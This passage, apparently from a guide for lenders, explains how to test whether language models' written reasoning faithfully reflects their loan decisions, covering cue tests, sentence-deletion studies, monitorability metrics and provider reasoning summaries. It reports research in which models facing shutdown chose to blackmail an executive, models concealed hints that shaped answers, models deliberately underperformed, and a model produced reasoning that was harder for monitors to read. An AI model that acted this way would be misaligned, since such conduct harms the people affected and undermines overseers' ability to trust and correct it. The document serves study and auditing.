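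Now suppose the model gave the applicant's sex as a reason in seven of the 140 files, or 5%. If sex never counted in favour of men, the 50 changes in that direction were all due to chance, and about 50 of the 90 in the other direction probably were too. That leaves about 40 changes caused by sex. Even if all seven mentions were among those 40, the model would have named sex in only about 18% of the cases where it changed the decision.

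Small tests can miss effects of this size. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest gap a test can detect with 80% probability when a fifth of the decisions change. At the 5% significance level, it is 6.3 percentage points with 400 pairs and 3.1 with 1,600. A lender that tests many attributes needs a stricter threshold, because otherwise one in 20 attributes with no effect would appear significant. A simple way to set the threshold is to divide 5% by the number of attributes. With 50 attributes, the threshold is 0.1%, and the smallest gap that 1,600 pairs can detect rises to 4.6 points.

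The size of the gap and the rate of mentions call for different responses. If an applicant's sex affects recommendations, the lender has a discrimination problem even if the model mentions the applicant's sex every time. The rate of mentions shows whether loan officers could have noticed the problem by reading the reasoning.

A legitimate factor, such as a missed payment, may be acceptable as an influence on the decision. But if the model's reasoning for a refusal mentions only the debt ratio, and removing the missed payment changes the refusal to an approval, the lender cannot copy that reasoning into an adverse action notice, because the notice would leave out a principal reason.

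A clean result covers only the attributes and prompt that the lender tested. Karvonen and Marks found that models that had seemed fair showed large gaps once the prompt included ordinary details about a company. A lender should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model version.

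## Checking whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

To test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, researchers change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes too. A cue test can show that the reasoning left out something that affected the answer, but not whether the reasoning itself had any effect.

### Editing the reasoning and asking again

Lanham and colleagues introduced four of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Suppose the lender's language model writes four sentences about the applicant before it recommends refusal:

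1. Her debts are high relative to her income.
2. She missed a payment in the last year.
3. Her account is less than a year old.
4. High debts together with a recent missed payment make default likely.

The lender keeps the first sentence, deletes the other three and makes the model give its recommendation immediately. It repeats this 100 times because the answer can vary. Suppose the model recommends refusal 96 times out of 100 with its full reasoning. If it still recommends refusal 95 times after the cut, the deleted sentences made almost no difference. If refusals fall to 40, the deleted sentences mattered a great deal. The lender should also run the test with no reasoning, since the first sentence may also be unnecessary.

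The written reasons may still be true even if the recommendation stays the same after the reasoning is cut. The loan file is still in the prompt, so the model may have taken the missed payment directly from there.

| Test | What the lender changes | If the recommendation stays the same | If it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | Keeps only sentence 1 | The later sentences were unnecessary | The later sentences contributed |
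| Inserted error | Replaces sentence 2 with "She has never missed a payment" | The model ignored the error or corrected it from the file | The model relied on the sentence |
| Paraphrase | Rewords every sentence but keeps its meaning | The meaning was enough | The original wording had an effect that a reader would not see |
| Filler | Replaces all four sentences with dots | The content was unnecessary | The content contributed |

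For the paraphrase test, a change is the worrying result. In the other three, a change is evidence that the model used its reasoning.

For all of these tests, the lender must be able to read and edit the model's chain of thought, so they won't work with products that show only a summary.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative and solving school maths problems. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also gave the model each sentence alone. Sufficiency is the share that were enough to reproduce the original answer.

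| Model | Necessity, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% | 79.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% | 44.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 1.6% |

Most general-purpose models scored below 18% for necessity on both tasks. The model o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scored 74–88% on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, it answered every question correctly but scored only 24% for necessity. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models produce "decorative" reasoning.

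Reasoning with low necessity can still be faithful, because reasoning often repeats itself. In the loan example, sentences 2 and 4 both mention the missed payment, so deleting either one leaves the fact in the text. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first. It needed the reasoning as a whole, yet deleting a single sentence almost never changed the answer.

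Redundancy could explain the lowest necessity scores, although Basu and Chakraborty argue that it cannot. They calculate that if a model has k independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% they infer at least 1,000 lines of reasoning, which would be absurd for a short film review. But their bound implies at most 1,000 lines, so two would satisfy it. With two complete lines, deleting any one sentence leaves the other line intact, so necessity would be zero.

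The prompts for the deletion test also repeated the film review, so a model could classify the review again without using the remaining sentences, even if those sentences correctly described what made it negative.

The very high scores need checking too. A review has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. When o4-mini had the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it matched only 1.6% of the time, and shuffling its sentences changed the answer in 91% of cases. One possible explanation is that the software often found no answer in o4-mini's reply and counted this as a change. There were problems extracting answers elsewhere in the study. Correcting the software reduced Claude's necessity on a news classification task from 73% to 3.5%.

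The study's most useful result for lenders comes from invented reviews. Three models with low scores had a necessity of 3–18% when the review contained one clear signal, but 28–35% when it contained conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. An application with a high income and a missed payment is more like the conflicting reviews, so a lender should include borderline files in its tests. It cannot rely on the prompt to raise necessity, which rose only from 14.1% to 15.4% when Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary.

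### Resampling from a chosen sentence

If the lender removes sentence 2 and lets the model continue, the model may mention the missed payment again in its next sentence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling. They keep the reasoning before a chosen sentence, have the model rewrite the rest many times, and compare the answers with those that followed the original sentence. They also count how many times they have to resample before the idea stays out of the text, and call this count resilience.

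They used this method on a fictional scenario in which a model faces shutdown and can blackmail the executive responsible. Some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Those sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A model can therefore state a plausible motive that has almost no effect on what it does. A lender could use the same method to check whether "high debts" in the reasoning affected the model's decision.

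The experiment also casts doubt on tests that insert sentences by hand. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit their own reasoning. An inserted error may therefore make a model seem less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

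Written reasoning can also affect the answer without revealing what shaped the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and placed its opening sentences under the same question with the hint removed. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual and not due to any single sentence.

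They found a similar pattern in hiring, using résumés and prompts from Karvonen and Marks. The model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Certain statements in its reasoning, such as that a candidate was overqualified, made rejection more likely. The model made such statements at different rates for Black women and White men, even though their résumés differed only in the name. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The bias mostly passed through reasons a recruiter would consider ordinary, and deleting those reasons would have changed some of the decisions.

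### Looking for a shortcut from the file to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a more general account of what these tests are looking for. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer only through the chain of thought, along the path P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut, P → A. They set three requirements:

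- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so once the reasoning is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

One way to measure completeness is to block the model's access to the prompt while it writes the answer, and calculate how far its answer probabilities move:

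D = Σ p(A | P, C) ln [p(A | P, C) / p(A | C)]

Suppose the model refuses the applicant with probability 95% when it has both the file and the reasoning, and 70% when it has only the reasoning. Then D is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30), or about 0.20. Something in the file affected the recommendation without passing through the written reasoning. If the second probability were 94%, D would be only about 0.001.

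Jia and colleagues also used gradients to measure how sensitive the answer was to the prompt and to the reasoning. They tested their measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the answer. According to four other language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the gradient measures and the sufficiency measure, but a necessity measure that blocked access to the reasoning ranked the models in the opposite order. These results are weak evidence for any of the measures because they compare only two models.

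Reasoning could also meet all three requirements and still hide a bias. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 described the same debt ratio differently depending on the applicant's religion. If those words fully determined the verdict, religion influenced it only through the chain of thought, but no reader could recognise the bias from one file.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

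Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They require it to be sound, to affect the conclusion and to disclose all the relevant causes. They don't expect the text to match every internal computation, but they point to cases where following the written steps literally would give a different answer from the model's. In one, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the error.

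They also estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, including 16 of the 42 medical papers, treated it as a way to interpret a model. They would still use the written reasoning to communicate with users, but without a causal test they would not present it as an account of how the model decided.

The reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, objects that cue tests fail to distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Its first experiment was an ordinary cue test on three small models. The test labelled at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought unfaithful, and three further experiments examined whether that label was justified.

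The first replaced the reasoning with dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases, and in up to 72% in one test of larger models. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it never mentioned the cue.

The second generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. If n responses followed the cue and c of them mentioned it, the estimate is

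faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the result for Gemma 3 4B was close to 0.9 with 16 responses. The other two small models stayed below 0.5. When the cue was in metadata or was a pattern of black squares marking the answers, extra responses made little difference for any of the three.

The paper takes the increase as a sign that the models often compress their reasoning and leave the cue out. But a model that mentions a cue in 13% of its responses has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A loan applicant receives the reasons from one response, so the 13% rate is the relevant one for her.

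The third experiment separated a cue's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose the model approves the applicant 4% of the time without the branch manager's favourable note from the cue test. If the lender adds the note but keeps the original reasoning, and approvals rise to 14%, the direct effect is 10 percentage points. If the lender instead leaves out the note but inserts the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, and approvals rise to 44%, the indirect effect is 40 points.

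The professor's opinion had a statistically significant indirect effect in all the small models on every dataset. So reasoning that never mentioned the professor still passed on some of his influence. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' results and is the reply's best evidence that such text is not just a story made up after the decision.

The initial cue test was less reliable. The language model that judged whether the reasoning mentioned the cue found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The conclusions from the filler test held when the researchers repeated it on responses that contained none of the cue's words.

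The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought can be useful, and the reply does not claim that all of them are faithful. The papers mainly disagree about whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful or only incomplete. Calling an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful does little to help a US lender, because a refusal notice that omits a principal reason breaks the law either way.

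### When the task is too hard to do without reasoning

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether reasoning becomes more informative when a model needs it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it gave three models maths questions they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as a calculation hidden in a note about a software change.

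METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. METR examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, and found only three that plausibly failed this test. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, even when the clue was complex.

METR then had another language model read the reasoning without seeing the original prompt and decide whether a clue had been available. It correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was so simple that the tested model did not need to reason about it.

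These are strong results for detecting hidden clues, but a loan recommendation differs from METR's questions. When a model gives the right answer to a maths problem it cannot solve, a reader can tell it used a clue because the derivation is missing. A loan refusal influenced by religion can still come with a believable argument about debt, leaving no gap for a reader to notice. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues, which may have made their reasoning easier to detect.

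### Monitorability and how OpenAI measures it

Researchers at OpenAI set aside the question of whether reasoning is faithful and measure monitorability, which depends on both the text and its reader. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use the formula

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

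They use three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests add something to the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that it changed the model's behaviour. One adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.
- Process tests use maths and physics problems that have only a few known solutions. The monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
- Outcome-property tests check for behaviour that the researchers can establish independently. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated.

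Intervention tests need the same kind of adjustment for chance as cue tests. Among the responses that show the behaviour in question, the researchers divide the share the monitor flags by the smallest share the intervention must have caused, and cap the result at 1. They also replace TNR with the geometric mean of its values with and without the intervention.

Most of the models OpenAI tested were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale studied. A developer could sometimes get similar performance and higher monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though it would cost more to run. OpenAI was assessing mostly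 its own models, and the monitor was another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected an earlier result from a test of whether models deliberately underperform. Monitorability had appeared to fall during training because the model had largely stopped deliberately underperforming, which left the score mostly reflecting random variation. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an intervention had a real effect and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. A lender can similarly use some runs to find attributes that affect decisions and fresh runs to measure how often the reasoning mentions them.

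### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra also scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most response lengths. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the chain of thought contained less incriminating information when the model misbehaved.

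This decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard tests. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, but that evidence came largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. Though Astra was harder to monitor, OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

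OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and suggested that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Weighing a few facts about a borrower is one of those tasks, so lenders may still face this risk.

Looped transformers may make future systems harder to read because they reuse the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) cites experts who feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's lower monitorability.

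### Catching misconduct and giving one person reasons

A monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases. Suppose religion improperly affected 100 of a lender's 10,000 decisions, and the lender's monitor was as accurate as METR's. The monitor would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 other decisions. Only about one flag in five would be correct, but the lender would discover that it had a problem and could investigate.

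A refusal notice has to meet a different standard, because its reasons must be right for one particular applicant. It must also include every principal reason, even one nobody thought to look for, whereas a monitor checks for a property chosen in advance, such as the use of religion.

Whether a reader can follow written reasoning also depends on what the reader already knows. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. A monitor can still follow the reasoning because it can fill in that step. But an applicant has no way to fill in a missed payment that the model used without mentioning, especially if the missed payment was someone else's.

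A lender can still use the chain of thought to find possible reasons and choose files to investigate. Before putting a reason in a notice, the lender should check it by rerunning the model on changed files, as it would for an attribution. It should run the same check on important facts that the reasoning does not mention.

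## Reading the reasoning summaries that products display

A lender must be able to read a chain of thought to test it, but the largest commercial providers do not make the full text available. At most, they return a reasoning summary, so a loan officer may be judging text that a different model wrote.

### Four layers between the decision and the reader

| Layer | Who or what produces it | What can be lost |
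|---|---|---|
| Computation | The model, as numbers | Nothing yet, but nobody can read it as reasons |
| Full chain of thought | The same model, one token at a time | Influences that never reached the text |
| Reasoning summary | A summariser, which may be another model | Anything the summariser treats as minor |
| Answer-text explanation | The model that made the recommendation | Anything it leaves out of its reply to the user |

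The summary and the answer are produced separately, both from the chain of thought. Anthropic says that its reasoning model never receives the summary, so nothing keeps the two consistent, and agreement between them does not confirm either one.

Suppose the applicant's file also contains her postcode, and the lender's language model refuses her in 95 of 100 runs. With a postcode from another part of the city and everything else the same, it refuses her in 40. The postcode clearly affects the recommendation. One of the original runs could produce these texts:

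| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | Her debts are high relative to her income. She missed a payment in the last year. Her postcode is in an area where many borrowers default. Her account is new. The risk is too high. |
| Reasoning summary | I considered the applicant's high debts, missed payment and short account history, and concluded that the risk is too high. |
| Answer-text explanation | Refuse. The applicant has high debts relative to her income and missed a payment in the last year. |
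| Refusal letter | High debts relative to income; a missed payment in the last year. |

The summary and the letter describe the applicant's file accurately, but both omit the postcode, which can stand in for ethnic origin. In the United States, the letter would also leave out a principal reason for the refusal. A loan officer who read only the summary would have no cause to look into either problem.

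Shortening the five sentences was enough to cause this, because the one about the postcode reads like background. A summariser that has only the text has no information about which sentences affected the answer, so it selects them by how important they seem. Apparent importance is a poor guide. In the blackmail experiment by Macar and colleagues, dramatic statements about survival had almost no effect on what the model did. A summary could keep a sentence like that and drop a dull one that changed the decision.

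The sentence in the full chain of thought gives the lender a reason to rerun the file with a different postcode, though it doesn't prove that the postcode affected the decision.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

The three companies' developer guides describe what their models return. The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Thinking* as it stood in November 2026 and the June 2026 versions of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, so OpenAI and Google may have changed their practice since June.

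| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers get by default | No readable reasoning from newer models; a summary from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models | The answer without a summary | The answer without a summary |
| Can they request a summary? | Yes | Yes, for models that support it | Yes, though it may be empty |
| Who writes the summary? | A different model from the one that did the reasoning | A "summarizer", which OpenAI does not describe further | Not specified |
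| Can they get the full reasoning? | Only in encrypted form | Only in encrypted form | Only in encrypted form |
| What the company says about accuracy | Summaries preserve the "key ideas" | No claim | Summaries offer "insights" into the reasoning |

The encrypted copy of the reasoning lets the model continue its earlier reasoning later in a conversation. The developer sends the copy back without being able to read it, so it is no use to a loan officer or an auditor. Anthropic says that showing a summary instead of the full text prevents misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for not showing the full text.

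None of the descriptions of accuracy includes an error rate. "Key ideas" is also an ambiguous standard for a lender, because a summary of the model's reasoning could keep the main argument for refusing the applicant but leave out its mention of the postcode.

Another version of Google's *Gemini thinking*, for a different programming interface, recommends the summaries for debugging, so that developers can see how Gemini "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". This is reasonable advice for fixing a prompt, because developers can change the prompt and see whether the output improves, but an applicant who receives the same text as the reason for her refusal cannot check it that way.

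The answer can also differ from the summary in harmless ways. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris."

### Blank summaries and other traps

A summary can be blank even when the model did reason. Anthropic's newer models return an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary, though the developer pays for the hidden reasoning either way. Anthropic may also withhold parts of the reasoning for safety, in which case the developer receives an encrypted block with no readable text. But sometimes the model did little or no reasoning, because Claude can skip it for simple requests. Google's summaries may also be empty for simple requests.

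A reasoning summary can be missing because of a fault or an undocumented condition. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* described the company's internal position that missing summaries from o3 and o3-pro were "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools. Another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returning empty summaries with the "concise" setting while two other settings still worked. A lender's software should therefore record which setting it used and flag a blank summary as missing.

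Some of the text that appears where a reasoning summary would is a progress update. Certain Claude models can write these short updates for the person watching while they use tools, for example to look up a credit file. If the developer has asked for summaries, the updates come back in the same format, and software cannot tell the two apart. An update such as "Checked the credit file, now comparing debts with income" describes what the model is doing but does not explain why it will refuse the loan.

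Asking the model to copy its chain of thought into the answer does not solve these problems. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models might refuse such requests. A lender can still ask for the reasons for a recommendation, but it will get an answer-text explanation rather than the model's chain of thought.

The providers do report how many tokens the reasoning used. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. Google also reports reasoning tokens separately. If a model used 4,000 tokens to assess an applicant and the summary has 200, the summary is 95% shorter than the reasoning. A reviewer can use these counts to work out how much text they have not seen, but not how many reasons were lost, because much of the missing text may have been repetition.

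### How Anthropic's practice changed

In early 2025, developers could read everything that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before its answer. Anthropic introduced summaries with the Claude 4 models later that year. According to the system card for those models, as quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3 when reasoning?*, a smaller model summarised only the longer thought processes, about 5% of the total, and Anthropic showed the rest in full.

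Anthropic's guide for developers, *Extended thinking*, was less clear on this point. Its June 2025 version contrasted Claude 4's summaries with the full output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and warned that the summarisation method could change. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated that summarisation affected only a small minority of cases. Participants in the forum discussion noticed that the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 omitted this statement.

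They disagreed about what that meant. One guessed that Anthropic still showed most of the reasoning in full, because it read so naturally. Another thought Anthropic might now be summarising all of it. They used the models and followed the subject closely but could not settle the question by reading the text, and a loan officer is unlikely to do better.

As of November 2026, the reasoning Anthropic shows developers is "never the raw chain of thought", and no setting changes that. Anthropic's guide does not give a date for the change. A lender that designed its review process around the 5% figure should assume that its officers now see only summaries, if they see any reasoning at all.

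### What answers leave out

Young's cue tests on 12 open-weight models show that answers can omit much of what the chain of thought contains. Both texts were available for these models, so he could search each separately for words related to the cue, such as "professor", "grader" or "unauthorized". On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers.

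| Model | Cue mentioned in the chain of thought | Cue mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful reasoning of all 12 models when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but its answers showed almost none of that faithfulness. A lender that chooses a model for its faithful chain of thought can't assume that the reasons in the model's answers will be equally faithful.

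The keyword method is crude, as Young acknowledges. Like his phrase search, it counts any mention of the cue, even if the model mentions the professor only to disagree with him. It also misses a chain of thought that calls the professor's opinion "the suggested answer". The 87.5% therefore measures how often the model mentions the cue, not how often it gives the cue as a reason for its answer.

The comparison also favours longer texts, which have more room for a keyword. Young's prompt told the models to select exactly one of four answers. A model that replied with a single letter could not have mentioned a professor in its answer, however open it was in its reasoning. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but some of it may be due to brevity, and the keyword rates cannot separate the two.

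If the model leaves out the postcode because its answers are short, asking for all the factors it considered may bring the postcode back. If the model still leaves it out, the longer answer only looks more complete. A lender can test this by running the same files with the old and new prompts, and should check that the new prompt does not change the recommendations.

### Measuring what a summary loses

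Young compared reasoning with answers, so his figures don't apply to summaries, which have a different writer and a different purpose. With an open-weight model, a lender can measure the loss directly:

1. Find files where changing the postcode changes the recommendation.
2. Pick out the chains of thought that give the postcode as a reason.
3. Have a summariser shorten each one several times, because its output can vary.
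4. Count how many summaries still give the postcode as a reason.
5. Count how many give a reason that was not in the chain of thought.

The last step catches invention. A summariser might add "unstable income" to a refusal because it often appears in texts about refused loans.

Suppose the postcode changed the recommendation on 200 files, and the model gave it as a reason in 120 of their chains of thought. With one summary for each, the postcode survives in 45. The share a reviewer can see is

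visible rate = disclosure rate × retention rate = 120/200 × 45/120 = 60% × 37.5% = 22.5%

assuming that the summariser never mentions the postcode when the chain of thought does not. With 120 chains of thought, the retention rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

For a commercial model, the lender can measure only how often the summary mentions the postcode, which is in 22.5% of the affected cases. The same figure would result if the model disclosed the postcode 25% of the time and the summariser kept 90% of those mentions. A developer would want to know whether the main problem was the model omitting the postcode or the summariser dropping it. Either way, the loan officer sees no mention of the postcode in more than three-quarters of the affected cases.

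A lender can also move the sentence about the postcode, or reword it from an aside into a stated reason, while keeping the rest of the chain of thought fixed. If the retention rate rises sharply, position or emphasis is affecting what the summariser keeps. Position may also matter in some commercial products. Anthropic says that with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the text it returns are more detailed than the rest, so a postcode mentioned at the start may be more likely to appear in the summary.

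These results apply to the summariser that the lender tested. A provider's own summariser may use a different model, instructions and target length, so a good result on an open-weight model does not guarantee a good result on a commercial one.

### What a lender can do

The most direct solution is to use a model whose full reasoning is available, such as one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host these models to return the raw chain of thought unless the request excludes it, although OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer this. GPT-OSS-120B is also the model whose answers never mentioned the cue in Young's test, so a lender that kept only its answers would lose almost all the benefit of using it here. The lender also has to check that the model's recommendations are good enough.

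Whichever model it uses, the lender should store the chain of thought, the summary, the answer and the letter in separate fields, where available, so that an auditor can find where the postcode disappeared. It should also record the model version, the display setting and the number of reasoning tokens. The lender may also have a duty to keep records.

The lender has to request the summary when it makes the decision. If it runs the file again a year later, the model will produce new reasoning, which may differ from that behind the original refusal. Storing the encrypted copy of the reasoning doesn't solve this, because Anthropic tells developers not to try to interpret it and only certain models can use it. For some newer models, the copy also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

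Cue tests should use the text that the reviewer will see. If loan officers see summaries, the lender should count how often the summaries give the postcode as a reason, because they may omit it even when the full chain of thought gives it. The lender should repeat the test when the provider changes its summariser, which could happen even if the model making the recommendation stays the same. Stored summaries help the lender notice such a change, because a sudden shift in their length or style may be the only sign of it.

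Finally, the screen should identify a summary as a summary. Headings such as "The model's reasoning" suggest that the officer is reading the original, and may affect how far they trust it. A more accurate label would be:

> Summary of the model's written reasoning. Another program may have written it, and it may leave out factors that affected the recommendation.

If the lender has tested the summaries, it can add the result to the label, for example that the summaries mentioned the postcode in 45 of the 200 test cases where the postcode changed the recommendation. The label should stay with the text when someone copies it into the applicant's file, since the next reader may be drafting her refusal letter.

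## Giving explanations to human reviewers

A loan officer who reviews a model's recommendations can err by accepting a wrong one (overreliance) or rejecting a correct one (underreliance). An explanation helps her if it makes her better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, but not if it only makes her accept more of both.

Experiments have given mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this kind of discrimination objectively. The interventions improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are a weak guide to how experienced loan officers would behave.

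### Shapley values in fraud review

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that included professionals. Thirty-seven people, five of them fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, two kinds of credit, income, and health risks in pregnancy. The screen showed the model's risk score, the case data, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley contributions, and reason codes derived from them. The researchers compared eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features, with a control that had no explanation. The layout stayed the same, and reviewers did not know which variant they were seeing.

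For each case, the reviewer decided whether it was a risk, then rated her confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The results are odds ratios. A value above 1 means that accuracy or confidence was higher than with no explanation, or that the explanation was clearer than average.

| How the variant fills in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
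| Fixed baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal sampling, values from the same person | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal sampling, values from different people | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual files | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| People with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

Suppose reviewers get 80% of cases right without an explanation, which is odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.19 would raise that to 83%, and one of 0.76 would lower it to 75%. None of the odds ratios for accuracy differed significantly from 1. For the best variant, the standard error is compatible with accuracy from about 77% to 87%. The results therefore show no reliable improvement, but they don't rule out a useful one.

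Confidence rose most with conditional sampling, counterfactual files and a baseline of averages. All three clearly made people surer of their decisions, but the decisions were no more accurate. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too strong, because uniform values and ordinary marginal sampling made little difference. A baseline of zeros lengthened the median review by 16%, and uniform values lengthened it by 11%.

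Reviewers' accuracy fell sharply as the model's error grew (odds ratio 0.19), so they tended to be wrong when the model was. The paper does not separately report how often they accepted correct outputs and how often they rejected wrong ones. An explanation could have improved one rate and worsened the other, leaving average accuracy the same.

The usual quality metrics did not predict which explanations people would find useful. The baseline of zeros did best on a deletion test, and the variant based on a chosen range of scores did best on a test that adds features back, but reviewers rated both as confusing. The score-range variant also concentrated its contributions on the fewest features, which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to read.

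Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. The findings give little support for explanations as a product feature. The researchers have published the review data but not the company's fraud dataset.

### Clinicians and biased models

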